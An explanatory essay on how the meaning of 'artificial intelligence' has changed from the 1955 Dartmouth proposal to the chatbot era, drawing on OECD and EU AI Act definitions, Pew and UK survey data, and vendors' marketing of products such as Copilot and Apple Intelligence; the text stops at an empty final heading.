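# What people take "AI" to mean, and how industry marketing has shaped it

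## What did "artificial intelligence" mean before chatbots?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a field of research that tries to make machines do things that seem to take intelligence when people do them. The term also covers any system that someone sells or describes as AI. For most of the field's roughly seventy years, it covered programs that played chess, proved theorems or gave medical advice, among many others. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people have used "AI" primarily to mean chatbots. The term's meaning had already shifted several times by then, so this use did not replace a single settled meaning.

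Half a century after choosing the name "artificial intelligence", the mathematician John McCarthy defined it in *What is Artificial Intelligence?* as "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, especially intelligent computer programs" (McCarthy, 2007). That definition leaves open what counts as intelligent, and people have answered that question differently in almost every decade since he chose the name.

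### A name for a summer workshop

The term "artificial intelligence" entered research in a funding request. In August 1955, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) sought support for ten men to spend two months of the following summer at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. The proposers were McCarthy, who taught mathematics at Dartmouth; Marvin Minsky of Harvard, who had built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets; Nathaniel Rochester, who managed information research at IBM; and Claude Shannon of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had developed the statistical theory of information. They conjectured that people can in principle describe any feature of intelligence, including learning, so exactly that a machine could simulate it. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, observes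 that calling this a conjecture spared them from defending it or defining its terms. Bender also holds that the name was marketing from the start.

The four listed seven topics. One was computers themselves, where they thought the main obstacle was people's inability to write good enough programs, more than any lack of speed or memory. The others were:

- how to program a computer to use a language
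- how to arrange imaginary neurons so that they form concepts
- how to measure the efficiency of a calculation
- how a machine might improve itself
- how it might form abstractions from sensory data
- whether creative thinking is competent thinking with some randomness added

The 1955 list therefore included both language and neural networks, the two main ingredients of today's chatbots, along with plenty that has little to do with either. The proposers used the name for a goal and left the technique open.

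McCarthy later gave two reasons for choosing the term "artificial intelligence." One was his disappointment with a collection of papers he had been editing with Shannon. Shannon did not want to seem arrogant and insisted on a modest title, so they called it *Automata Studies*, after the mathematics of abstract machines. Contributors mostly sent that kind of mathematics, and McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian. For the summer project, he recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), "I wanted to nail the flag to the mast."

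McCarthy's other reason for choosing a new name was to distance his work from the rival field of cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things. Cybernetics was already well known, and Norbert Wiener was its leading figure. In a review of the book *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy wrote that the cyberneticians' focus on analog feedback had seemed misguided, and that he had wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

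Both accounts come from about thirty years after the event, and McCarthy warned that the memoir rested on memory alone. But they are compatible, and neither is especially flattering, which makes them more credible. McCarthy also vaguely remembered having met the phrase somewhere before. He may be right, since the etymology site Wordorigins, in *artificial intelligence / AI* (2025), traces it to science fiction, where it first referred to the mental powers of robots. The phrase therefore appears to be older than 1955, when it was coined as the name of the research field.

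Participants at the Dartmouth workshop openly disputed the name "artificial intelligence", according to two histories of the field, by Margaret Boden and Pamela McCorduck, quoted in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* (Artzi, 2025). Some preferred "cybernetics", "automata studies" or "machine intelligence". Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had brought a working program that proved theorems in logic, favoured "complex information processing" and kept using it for years. The Rockefeller Foundation gave the organisers half the money they had requested, and most people came for short, partly overlapping visits. McCarthy remembered no real joint work and thought the workshop's main contribution was naming the subject.

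### Rules, experts and a long winter

Over the next two decades the term narrowed. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), the historian of computing Thomas Haigh describes how the founders of the leading American laboratories all came to favour the symbolic approach, in which a computer manipulates symbols according to coded rules of logic. A famous example was SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for a 1971 thesis. A user typed questions and commands about a simulated table of coloured blocks, and the program typed back correct answers, even to questions about its own earlier moves. Winograd later admitted that he had carefully scripted the program's famous dialogue, and said that it never worked reliably even within its small simulated world. Joseph Weizenbaum had already published a chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist using a small set of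 hand-written rules, such as swapping "I" and "you" and returning the user's statement as a question.

Meanwhile, the term stopped covering neural networks. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt had built the Mark I Perceptron, a machine that joined a 400-pixel camera to 512 adjustable weights and eight outputs. Training raised or lowered the weights until the machine gave the right outputs for the sample images. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how few patterns a network with one layer of weights could recognise. By the early 1980s, one standard AI textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences and the others ignored them. Much of the research continued in engineering and psychology departments, under names such as "pattern recognition".

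The term "artificial intelligence" had its first commercial boom in the 1980s with expert systems, which Haigh covers in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024). To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist and wrote down what the specialist knew as rules. The engineer then ran the rules on test cases, traced each mistake to the rule behind it, and went back to the specialist for a correction. Mycin used such rules to diagnose blood infections. XCON, which started with 480 rules, turned customers' orders into factory configurations for the computer manufacturer DEC, which boasted that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. At its peak in the late 1980s, the phrase "expert systems" was as common as "artificial intelligence" in Google's large collection of digitised English text.

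At a 1984 conference, Drew McDermott of Yale warned of a worst case in which the start-ups failed, the funding vanished and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Most of that happened. Companies that had bought software to replace experts had to hire new experts to maintain it (DEC had 59 technical staff on the job by 1989), and the Pentagon's research agency gave up its flagship project for a self-driving military vehicle. People in the field call the slump that followed the "AI winter". Many histories add an earlier one in the 1970s, after critical reports to funders in the United States and Britain. Haigh doubts it, because the main American association of AI specialists grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership does not measure funding, though, and Haigh allows that the best-funded laboratories may have suffered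 while the wider field grew. There is no such dispute about the later winter, and by 2010 "artificial intelligence" appeared in Google's text collection less than a third as often as at its peak.

AI work continued under other names. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that vendors resold the idea behind expert systems as "business logic", while neural-network researchers spoke of "machine learning", "deep learning" or "big data". An IBM team that made great advances in speech recognition did not think of its work as AI, although the Pentagon's agency had classified the same problem as AI in the 1970s. When the chair of Europe's main AI conference invited machine-learning specialists to help choose its papers in 2011, few were interested. But universities kept teaching AI courses, and IBM proudly applied the label to Watson, which beat human champions on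 the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

AI textbooks had dropped neural networks in the 1970s. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network called AlexNet in a contest to recognise the contents of photographs, and it beat every rival by a wide margin. Investors rushed to fund the technique, at first mostly under the name "machine learning". In early 2024 Haigh wrote that "artificial intelligence" had only in the last few years come to refer mainly to deep learning and generative systems. That is a historian's judgement, since counts of a phrase show how often people used it, not what they meant by it.

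### The AI effect

Success, as well as failure, has led people to stop calling things AI. People often treat a task as a mark of intelligence until a computer can do it, then decide it never required much. Researchers call this the AI effect. AI Myths' *The term AI has a clear meaning*, which disputes the claim in its title, quotes the usual summary, a line attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler: "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Chess is the standard example. Beating a grandmaster once seemed close to impossible for a machine, but the feat lost some of its glamour when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Similarly, hardly anyone would call a pocket calculator intelligent, though it is far better than any human at arithmetic.

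A less famous example is optical character recognition, the software that turns a scanned page into editable text. The OECD's explainer *What is AI?* notes that the public no longer regards character recognition as AI, even though it uses textbook AI methods.

The evidence for this effect comes from examples like these, which are weaker evidence than measurements, and the effect describes the general public better than it describes specialists. The OECD still discusses Deep Blue as an AI system, and Bender includes chess programs among the things people call AI. Still, few everyday things were called AI by 2010, partly because software lost the name when it became routine, as well as when it disappointed during the winter years.

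### How the technical terms nest

AI is the broadest of the terms in common use. Machine learning, one way of doing AI, means building software by fitting it to data instead of writing every rule by hand. A chess program that searches through possible moves using rules its programmer wrote is AI in the traditional sense, but it involves no machine learning. An e-mail spam filter usually does involve machine learning. Developers start with messages that people have marked as spam or not spam, and adjust the software until it labels them the same way.

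Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, sound, video or code, such as a program that draws a picture from a written description. Nearly all of today's generative systems are built with machine learning. A large language model (LLM) is one kind of generative AI. Its developers train it on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to follow instructions. E-mail programs that draft replies typically use an LLM. ChatGPT, the best-known chatbot, is a product that adds other software to an LLM.

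"Machine learning" refers to a method, "generative AI" to a kind of output and "chatbot" to a way of using software, so the categories do not fit neatly inside one another. ELIZA, for example, was a chatbot that used no machine learning.

Much of AI does not use LLMs. A film or music service's recommendation system estimates what a customer will want next from what that customer and others chose before, and it can do this without an LLM. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which biologists use widely, runs on neural networks and predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, but it can't hold a conversation. Bender argues that listing such separate systems under one name gives the illusion of a single flexible machine. LLMs have weakened that argument a little, since one model can now translate, summarise and write code, but the argument still holds for recommendation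 systems and AlphaFold.

### Two official definitions

Governments that want to regulate AI need to define it rather than rely on common usage. In May 2019, the OECD's member countries agreed on a definition of an "AI system", which they chose as more concrete than "AI". The 2019 version defined it as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives that humans have set.

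The OECD revised its definition of an AI system in November 2023. A system's objectives may now be "explicit or implicit" because, as the OECD explained, nobody programs aims directly into a model like ChatGPT, which acquires them partly from imitating human text and partly from human feedback. Under the revised definition, a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The OECD also added "content" to the list of outputs to make clear that the definition covers generative AI, while noting that content is technically a subset of the outputs already listed.

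The European Union took over most of this wording for its AI Act, whose definition has applied since February 2, 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break the definition into seven elements. The Commission approved a draft that February and issued the final text in July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but they discuss spam filters, spreadsheets and GPT-style text generators by name. Here are the seven elements applied to a trained spam filter, a spreadsheet formula that adds up a column, and an LLM chatbot.

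| Element | Spam filter | Spreadsheet formula | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on a machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has some independence from human control | Yes, it sorts mail unaided | Arguable | Yes, nobody dictates its replies |
| Adapts after release (optional) | Sometimes | No | Sometimes |
| Has explicit or implicit objectives | Yes, to match human labels | Yes, to add up the column | Yes, partly implicit in its training |
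| Infers how to generate outputs | Yes, from labelled e-mails | No, a person wrote the whole rule | Yes, from large amounts of text |
| Produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | A prediction: spam or not | Doubtful, a total | Content |
| Can influence its surroundings | Yes, mail goes to the junk folder | Yes, if someone acts on the figure | Yes |
| **AI system under the Act?** | **Yes** | **No** | **Yes** |

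Under the EU's AI Act, software must be capable of inference to count as AI. In a recital, an explanatory passage of the Act, EU lawmakers excluded software that only executes rules defined solely by people. A spam filter that deletes every message containing a word from a fixed list would therefore probably not count as AI, although its user might not notice any difference from a filter that uses inference. A spreadsheet with a built-in AI assistant could meet the definition.

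The guidelines are harder to follow near the boundary of what counts as AI. The Commission counts early medical expert systems as AI because they draw conclusions from encoded knowledge, even though people wrote their rules. Yet it lists a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by a fixed formula among the systems that may fall outside, although this is roughly what AI researchers spent decades building. It also leaves out some software that uses machine learning, such as very simple forecasts that a basic statistical rule could match. The Commission comes close to adopting the AI effect when it suggests that, for programs that speed up mathematical optimisation, many years of established use may be a sign that the software does only "basic data processing".

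## Has "AI" come to mean chatbots?

Chatbots are now the kind of AI Americans most often think of first, but fewer than a third name them. Many people also recognize AI in spam filters, recommendation systems and other products when a survey lists them. So for most people, chatbots seem to be the leading example of AI rather than the whole meaning of the word. Surveys from before ChatGPT came out asked different questions, so it is harder to say how much this has changed since then.

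### What comes to mind first

The most direct evidence comes from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation, which surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and published the results in June in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Pew recruits its panel by sampling home addresses at random and weights the answers to match the adult population. The margin of error for the whole sample was 1.6 percentage points. For the first time, Pew asked people to name, briefly, "the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind".

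Researchers can call this a first-association question because it asks what comes to mind first and lets people answer in their own words. Pew sorted the answers into 20 categories, plus "other".

| First answer | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| Chatbots, in general or by brand | 29% |
| Robots and science fiction | 8% |
| Images and videos | 7% |
| Generative AI and LLMs | 6% |
| The internet and technology in general | 4% |
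| A negative view of AI | 4% |
| Search engines | 3% |
| Virtual assistants; news and information; social media | 2% each |
| Work and jobs; writing and editing; medicine; customer service assistants; telemarketing, robocalls and ads; scams and fraud; technology companies | 1% each |
| AI agents; driverless cars; education | Under 0.5% each |
| Other | 16% |
| No answer | 8% |

Chatbots, images and videos, and generative AI add up to 42%, making generative products the largest cluster by far but not a majority. Excluding people who gave no answer raises the figure only to 46%.

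The total depends on what the cluster includes. Adding virtual assistants, customer service assistants and writing tools would raise it to 46% of all adults. Adding search engines as well would raise it to 49%, or 53% of those who answered, if the people who named them were thinking of the AI summaries that now appear above search results. Some of the 16% in "other" may also belong in the cluster. A generous count could therefore just reach a majority for generative AI as a whole, but no reasonable count would reach one for chatbots alone.

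A first-association question measures which example stands out, not which things people would agree to call AI. Someone who thinks of a robin on hearing the word "bird" still knows that an owl is one. The answers also don't track what people own or use. In the same survey, 35% of adults said they had a smart speaker, such as an Amazon Echo, but only 2% named virtual assistants first. Six in ten said they read AI summaries in search results, but 3% named search engines. About half of adults use chatbots, but the share who named them is 20 points lower, so many users must have thought of something else.

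The wording probably also affected the answers. Asking for a "type" of AI implies that AI comes in types, and it invites people to name a product more than to give a definition or a feeling, though 4% offered a negative view anyway. But in Pew's published list of questions, this one comes before any that mention chatbots, so the survey probably did not suggest the most popular answer. Chatbots beat robots and science fiction by 21 points, which is too large a lead to be due to sampling error.

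### What people said before ChatGPT

Pew's question has only one round of answers, so it cannot show a change. The closest earlier comparison is a British study, *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), which surveyed 1,078 people from a market research panel. Of these, 85% had heard of AI, and 622 answered the question "How would you describe Artificial Intelligence to a friend?"

In 42% of the answers, people described computers doing things that resemble human thought, such as learning or making decisions, and 25% mentioned robots. About one in eight expressed a hope or a fear, such as "Computers doing things instead of people. I hate it". Fourteen people mentioned fiction, most often the film *AI: Artificial Intelligence*. The published results have no category for chatbots.

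The 25% for robots in the British survey is not directly comparable with Pew's 8%, so the two figures don't show that chatbots have displaced robots. Cave and colleagues calculated their percentage from the people who wrote a description, while Pew included all adults, even those who gave no answer. The 156 people who mentioned robots make up about 14% of everyone in the British survey. Cave and colleagues also asked for an explanation, which might mention robots in passing, whereas Pew asked for a single example. Given these differences and the difference in country, the comparison shows at most that robots were prominent in British descriptions of AI before ChatGPT and are now a distant second in American first answers.

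The UK government's tracker survey has the advantage of asking the same thing both before and after ChatGPT. It invites people who have heard of AI to type one word that best represents how they feel about it. CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, from the government's former Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, gives the results for 2022 and 2023. DSIT's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), from the science and technology department, adds those for 2024. Dividing the counts by the number of valid answers gives these shares:

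| | June–July 2022 | August 2023 | July–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid answers | 3,132 | 3,453 | 3,225 |
| "Robot" | 228 (7.3%) | 151 (4.4%) | 103 (3.2%) |
| "Scary" | 292 (9.3%) | 423 (12.3%) | 444 (13.8%) |

"Robot" was the second most common word before ChatGPT and the fifth most common a year later. By 2024 its share had fallen by more than half. DSIT suggests that people may have moved from a sensational idea of AI to a more realistic one as they took up chatbots.

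DSIT's reading is plausible, but the question was about feelings, so "robot" may have declined because more people had an emotion to report instead. Mentions of "scary" rose slightly more than mentions of "robot" fell. DSIT's discussion of the words gives no count for "chatbot" or "ChatGPT", which would be the natural evidence for its reading. The tracker is good evidence that robots came to mind less often after 2022, but much weaker evidence about what replaced them.

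### Hearing "a lot" about AI

The share of US adults who say they have heard or read "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% in 2023, 40% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026). Pew collected the first figure about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so it is not quite a baseline from before chatbots.

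Until 2026, Pew's question opened by explaining that AI learns tasks people typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures. The 2026 version dropped the explanation and asked only how much people had heard about AI. The change can't explain most of the rise, because 21 of the 22 points came before it. But it makes the last step, from 47% to 48%, impossible to interpret, because the new wording could have masked a real increase or decrease that year.

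The change also affects what the answers mean. Before 2026, Pew gave respondents a broad description of AI, and none of its examples involved conversation. In 2026, respondents had to rely on their own idea of AI, which for many was probably a chatbot.

Awareness of chatbots has grown faster than awareness of AI. In August 2024, 28% of Americans had heard a lot about chatbots, 12 points fewer than had heard a lot about AI. By February 2026, the figure for chatbots was 44%, and the gap had narrowed to 4 points. This could be because people were coming to see the two as the same subject, or because chatbots had become famous while people still regarded them as one kind of AI among several.

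British surveys show a similar rise in confidence. According to DSIT, the share of online respondents who say they could explain AI at least partly rose from 57% in 2022 to 71% in 2024. DSIT doesn't ask them to give that explanation, so its tracker doesn't show what they would have said.

### Recognising AI in other products

If "AI" had come to mean only chatbots, people would say that a spam filter or a music service doesn't use it. Researchers can test this with a recognition question, in which people see a list of products or uses and pick the ones they think involve AI.

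The fullest test is a quiz that Pew gave to 11,004 US adults in December 2022. Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023), in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, describe six multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers and a "not sure" option. One question, for example, set a wearable fitness tracker that analyses exercise and sleep against a thermometer, a home COVID-19 test and a pulse oximeter, a device that measures oxygen in the blood. The shares who chose correctly were:

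- fitness trackers: 68%
- customer service chatbots: 65%
- product recommendations based on past purchases: 64%
- security cameras that recognise faces: 62%
- music playlist recommendations: 57%
- e-mail services that sort out spam: 51%

Slightly more people recognised AI in a fitness tracker than in a chatbot, and only one percentage point fewer recognised it in product recommendations. So two weeks after ChatGPT's release, most Americans could apply the word "AI" to several things that don't hold conversations. But only 30% got all six questions right, and 31% got two or fewer.

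The format probably makes people look slightly better at recognizing AI than they are. They know that one of the four answers involves AI, so a random guess would be right a quarter of the time. Picking the most digital-sounding item from a list is also easier than noticing AI in one's own inbox.

Spam filters came last, although those that use machine learning count as AI under the EU's AI Act. This could be the AI effect, since spam filtering has become routine. It could equally be that many people have never wondered how their e-mail service identifies spam. The quiz results are consistent with both explanations.

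Among people with a postgraduate degree, 53% got everything right, compared with 14% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Age also mattered, as much for chatbots as for anything else. Among adults under 30, 75% recognised AI in customer service chatbots, compared with 45% of those aged 65 and over. For playlists, the figures were 65% and 39%.

Knowing where AI is used also seems to affect how much people think they use it. Of those who scored full marks, 44% said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, compared with 12% of those with low scores. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in use, because Kennedy and colleagues also found that high scorers spend more time online. But people who don't count recommendations as AI will also report using it less.

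This complicates the much-repeated claim by the polling company Gallup (2025) that nearly all Americans use products with AI in them and almost two-thirds are unaware of it. Gallup and an organisation called Telescope surveyed 3,975 US adults in late 2024. Only 36% said they had used an AI-enabled product in the past week, yet 99% had used at least one of six common products that Gallup classed as AI-enabled. These included navigation apps and virtual assistants, according to Axios' *Nearly all Americans use AI, though most dislike it, poll shows* (2025).

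In *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps*, Jones (2025) compared this to not knowing all the ingredients in a takeaway dinner. The comparison assumes that people lack knowledge. But Gallup calculated the "unaware" share from the gap between two answers, and that gap has another possible explanation. Some people may know that a navigation app predicts traffic and still not think of it as an "AI-enabled product". They would disagree with Gallup about what "AI" covers, but would not necessarily be wrong about how the app works. Telescope also backs technology projects, so "nearly everyone already uses AI" is a convenient finding for it. This doesn't make the figures false, but "unaware" is an interpretation of them.

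British surveys that label each tool as "AI" avoid this problem, but they don't test whether people would have applied the label themselves. *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026), which the government published in January 2026, uses a survey that the polling company Ipsos ran in February and March 2024. Among people who had heard of AI, 72% had used predictive text in the past month, 57% virtual assistants and 53% online recommendations. Generative chatbots came fourth at 35%, and 17% had used image generators. Overall, 73% of the public counted as recent users of AI, about twice the share of Americans who told Gallup they had used an AI product. The surveys cover different countries and time spans, but most of the gap probably arises because the British survey specified which tools counted as AI, while Gallup left that to respondents.

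By the winter of 2025–26, chatbots had moved to the top of another official list by a small margin. DSIT (2026) surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 and over in the UK and found that 56% had in the past three months used AI that produces human-like text or speech, while 54% had used digital assistants such as Siri and Alexa. Far fewer had used tools for making images, video or music (32%), workplace systems that act on their own (19%) or robotic devices such as self-steering vacuum cleaners (14%).

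The newer survey did not list predictive text, recommendations or spam filters, so these results do not show that chatbots overtook predictive text. The omissions may reflect a narrower idea of what counts as AI, but they could also reflect the two surveys' different purposes.

Pew combined the two approaches in its February 2026 survey. It first asked people whether they had a thermostat, a doorbell or a vacuum cleaner, then explained how some models use AI and asked whether theirs did. By their answers, 18% of all adults had an AI doorbell, 13% an AI vacuum cleaner and 11% an AI thermostat. At most 4% of each device's owners said they weren't sure. People given an explanation can therefore readily decide whether the word "AI" fits a household device, even though hardly anyone would mention that device first.

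The evidence lacks a recent repeat of the 2022 quiz. Gallup and the British surveys measured use, so they cannot show whether Americans have become better or worse at recognising AI outside chatbots since ChatGPT's release.

### Evidence from word use

Unlike surveys, which record people's answers to a pollster's questions, studies of ordinary writing could show what people mean by "AI" when they use the term unprompted. The evidence from such studies is limited and mixed.

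*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (2023) found that tweets about AI increased after ChatGPT's release, as did Google searches for "AI" in the United States and worldwide. The increase in searches is a sign of interest, but it is weak evidence of what people hoped to find.

The same study compared the words most typical of tweets about AI before and after ChatGPT's release. The earlier words included "data", "machine" and "bigdata", the vocabulary of people who work with the technology. The later words included "openai" and "gpt", even though the researchers had excluded the names of generative AI tools. This suggests a shift towards chatbots, but the top five later words also included "memecoins" and "binance", because cryptocurrency promoters had taken up the subject of AI. Twitter's users also don't represent the public, and the study appeared within about six months of the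 release.

News writing shifted in a similar way. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) used software to label the roles that people and things play in sentences, and found that AI, especially ChatGPT, came to appear much more often as a speaker.

The widest sample of writing gives the least support to the idea that "AI" now means chatbots. *DHPLT* (2026) studies changes in word meaning using large collections of web pages from 2011–2015, 2020–2021 and 2024. The researchers had a language model predict which other words could replace a given word in sentences from these pages. If "AI" had become a near-synonym for "chatbot", the later predictions should include many words related to chatbots.

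In the earliest period, the substitutes for "ai" were mostly non-technical or related to games and cars. By 2020–2021, they included "robotics", "animation", "IoT" (the internet of things, or everyday objects connected to the internet), "healthcare" and "art". The researchers then expected to see words connected with LLMs, but were surprised to find few. They noticed instead that the tone had become more pessimistic.

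This was a small manual check of four English words, and it shouldn't carry much weight. A model can suggest only words it has learned, which may put recent product names at a disadvantage. A phrase such as "AI will change medicine" may also lead a model to suggest "technology" even when the writer meant ChatGPT. Still, the result fits the surveys better than one showing that "AI" had come to mean only chatbots. On the web, as in people's answers to Pew, "AI" kept much of its older, vaguer meaning.

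## How did vendors use the word?

Companies that sell software and devices have used "AI" in two conflicting ways. They have put the label on photo editors, thermostats and thousands of phone apps, stretching it to cover almost any feature that seems clever. They have also presented chatbots as the arrival of AI, which gave people one vivid example to think of. Both habits are older than ChatGPT, but they grew enormously after its release in November 2022. The big advertising budgets came later, after tens of millions of Americans had tried a chatbot.

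### Relabelling existing software

The simplest method is to call a feature "AI" when the company could have sold it under another name. When it announced a Windows update in September 2023, Microsoft (2023) wrote that it had "enhanced" the drawing program Paint "with AI" and listed three additions: background removal, an image generator called Cocreator, and layers. The first two are AI by most definitions. Layers, which let someone edit one part of a drawing without changing the rest, have been common in image editors since the 1990s and don't need AI.

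A few lines later in the same announcement, Microsoft says that the Snipping Tool, which captures what is on the screen, can now copy text out of an image. This is character recognition, which does use textbook AI methods. Microsoft applied the AI label to Paint's layers but didn't mention AI here, presumably because Paint's additions included an image generator and the Snipping Tool's did not.

Real changes to a product can make relabelling hard to spot. The Nest Learning Thermostat went on sale in 2011 as a device that learned a household's habits. In August 2024 Google, which had bought Nest, launched a redesigned version. The announcement, *The Nest Learning Thermostat is smarter and sleeker than ever* (Roth, 2024), opened with Gemini, Google's brand for its LLMs and chatbot. According to Android Authority's *Google launches new Nest Thermostat that looks like a giant Pixel Watch* (2024),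 new AI on the device also worked out a temperature schedule faster and more accurately. But the thermostat's basic job was still the one Nest had sold as "learning" for thirteen years. In February 2026, a Pew survey question for Americans gave Nest models as examples of thermostats that use AI to learn heating and cooling patterns.

The label is now very common in app stores. Sensor Tower, a company that tracks apps and advertising, found more than 200,000 iPhone and Android apps that promote AI features in their descriptions, according to Marketing Brew's *Advertisers have spent $1.3 billion on digital ads touting AI* (2026). It also estimated that brands of all kinds spent $1.3 billion between January and May 2026 on digital ads that mention AI in their products, 48% more than in the same months of 2025. Spending on such ads for health and wellness products rose 165%.

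Meanwhile, the number of new generative AI apps had fallen steeply from its peak in early 2023. Much of the recent growth in the label therefore probably comes from other kinds of apps. Some of them will have added an LLM and others only a phrase, and a count of descriptions can't tell these apart. (Whether such a phrase is legally false is a separate question.)

### Naming whole product lines

Google made AI a company slogan six years before ChatGPT. In *A personal Google, just for you*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2016), predicted that computing would move from "mobile-first" to "AI-first" over the next ten years. He was using the word broadly. The following May, Google's *Making AI work for everyone* repeated the slogan and illustrated it with a phone camera that could read a Wi-Fi password off a router, software that spotted genetic variants, a search feature for job seekers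 and an algorithm that detected the spread of breast cancer. The post also praised the Google Assistant, which people could talk to, but as one example among many.

Microsoft's main AI brand is narrower. "Copilot" began as the name of a tool for programmers. In 2023 Microsoft also gave the name to assistants in Windows and its office software, and that November it renamed its search chatbot Copilot, replacing the more descriptive "Bing Chat". In January 2025 it began renaming the Microsoft 365 app, where people open and share their documents, "Microsoft 365 Copilot". Word and Excel kept their names, but the app people opened just to find a spreadsheet was now named after an AI assistant.

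Apple avoided the term for longer. Nvidia mentioned AI more than any other large American company on its investor call for the last quarter of 2023, while Apple didn't make the top ten. *Companies love to say “AI”* attributes this to Apple's preference for the term "machine learning". In June 2024, Apple (2024) announced "Apple Intelligence", a "personal intelligence system" built around generative models. Goldman (2024), in *Apple’s big AI announcements were all about AI*, found it typical of Apple to turn the technology's initials into its own brand. Apple had used machine learning in iPhones for years, for example to recognise their owners' faces, but saved the name "Intelligence" for a launch centred on generative AI.

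Chip makers and computer companies extended the label to hardware in 2023, when they began promoting the "AI PC", a computer with an extra processor designed to run machine-learning models. Microsoft set a stricter standard in May 2024 with its "Copilot+ PC", whose extra processor must perform at least 40 trillion operations a second. The name "AI PC" is confusing for anyone who takes AI to mean chatbots, because ChatGPT runs in data centres and works just as well on a computer without the extra processor.

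These names link "AI" to different things. Google's slogan covered most of machine learning, the AI PC is named for a component, and Copilot and Apple Intelligence tie the word to generative AI. If product names alone had shaped what people mean by "AI", those meanings would probably have varied widely. That fits the many less common answers Pew received better than it fits chatbots' lead over every other answer.

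### Presenting a model as someone to talk to

Companies also encouraged people to think of AI as a conversational partner. Pichai introduced the Google Assistant in 2016 as a way to have "a natural conversation between you and Google". OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 described a model that could answer follow-up questions, admit its mistakes and challenge incorrect premises. OpenAI had trained the underlying LLM to write one side of a dialogue.

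In 2023, Microsoft marketed Copilot as "your everyday AI companion". It announced "a new era of AI", which it credited to combining chat interfaces with LLMs. A reader who knew nothing else about the field could reasonably conclude that "AI" now meant a chatbot.

The chat interface may have influenced people more than any slogan. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, argue that ChatGPT's release made conversation the standard form of AI in the public imagination. Their paper is mainly about harm, but it also describes how the design of a chatbot gives users a particular idea of what they are dealing with:

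- A chatbot usually gives a single answer, whereas a search engine lists sources that a person has to compare. The answer therefore looks like the judgement of someone who has already done the comparing.
- It refers to itself as "I" and takes turns, and people tend to apply social rules to anything that does this, even when they know it is a machine.
- It accepts ordinary language, so the same box can produce an essay, an edited document or a picture. Earlier software required people to learn a different tool for each.

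Someone who does all these things in one window can reasonably think of AI as a single thing that people talk to. Spam filters don't give that impression because they run in the background.

Ghosh and colleagues also describe what companies could have built instead. People can steer a model with sliders, forms, rule editors or interactive simulations, and some recent products move in this direction. Google's NotebookLM, for example, organises its answers around documents the user has uploaded and cites them line by line. Companies can also build AI into existing tools, where it takes a defined input and returns a result the user can check. If LLMs had reached the public mainly in these forms, many people might now think of them as features of other programs, much like a spell-checker.

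That is plausible, but Ghosh and colleagues don't measure it. Their evidence about the public imagination is that billions of people use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each month. Those numbers measure how popular chatbots are, not what their users think AI is, and in Pew's survey most people named something other than a chatbot. An experiment could test the claim by giving two groups the same model, one through a chat window and the other through a form, and asking both what they understand by "AI".

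### Promising the next stage

Some of the industry's words describe what AI is about to become. The most prominent recent one is "agent", a system that carries out a task with several steps instead of only answering questions. After OpenAI and Anthropic both advertised during the Super Bowl in February 2026, Goldman (2026) wrote that competition was shifting from models to agents. LimeChat, an Indian start-up quoted by Ghosh and colleagues, promises customers that "once you hire a LimeChat agent, you never have to hire again". The slogan works because call-centre workers were already called agents, and LimeChat hopes to replace more than 80% of them.

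"Reasoning" entered the sales vocabulary in September 2024, when OpenAI introduced its o1 model in a post titled *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, and its developers train it by rewarding the attempts that end in correct answers. This greatly improved results in mathematics and programming, so the word described a real technical change, though people disagree about whether it is the right word.

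"AGI" and "superintelligence" are further removed from anything a customer could buy. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Both companies were describing systems they hoped to build, but they also offer chatbots. Customers who hear these promises may well see today's chatbots as early versions of those systems, though they are less likely to see a spam filter that way.

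### How much did companies say it, and how much did they spend?

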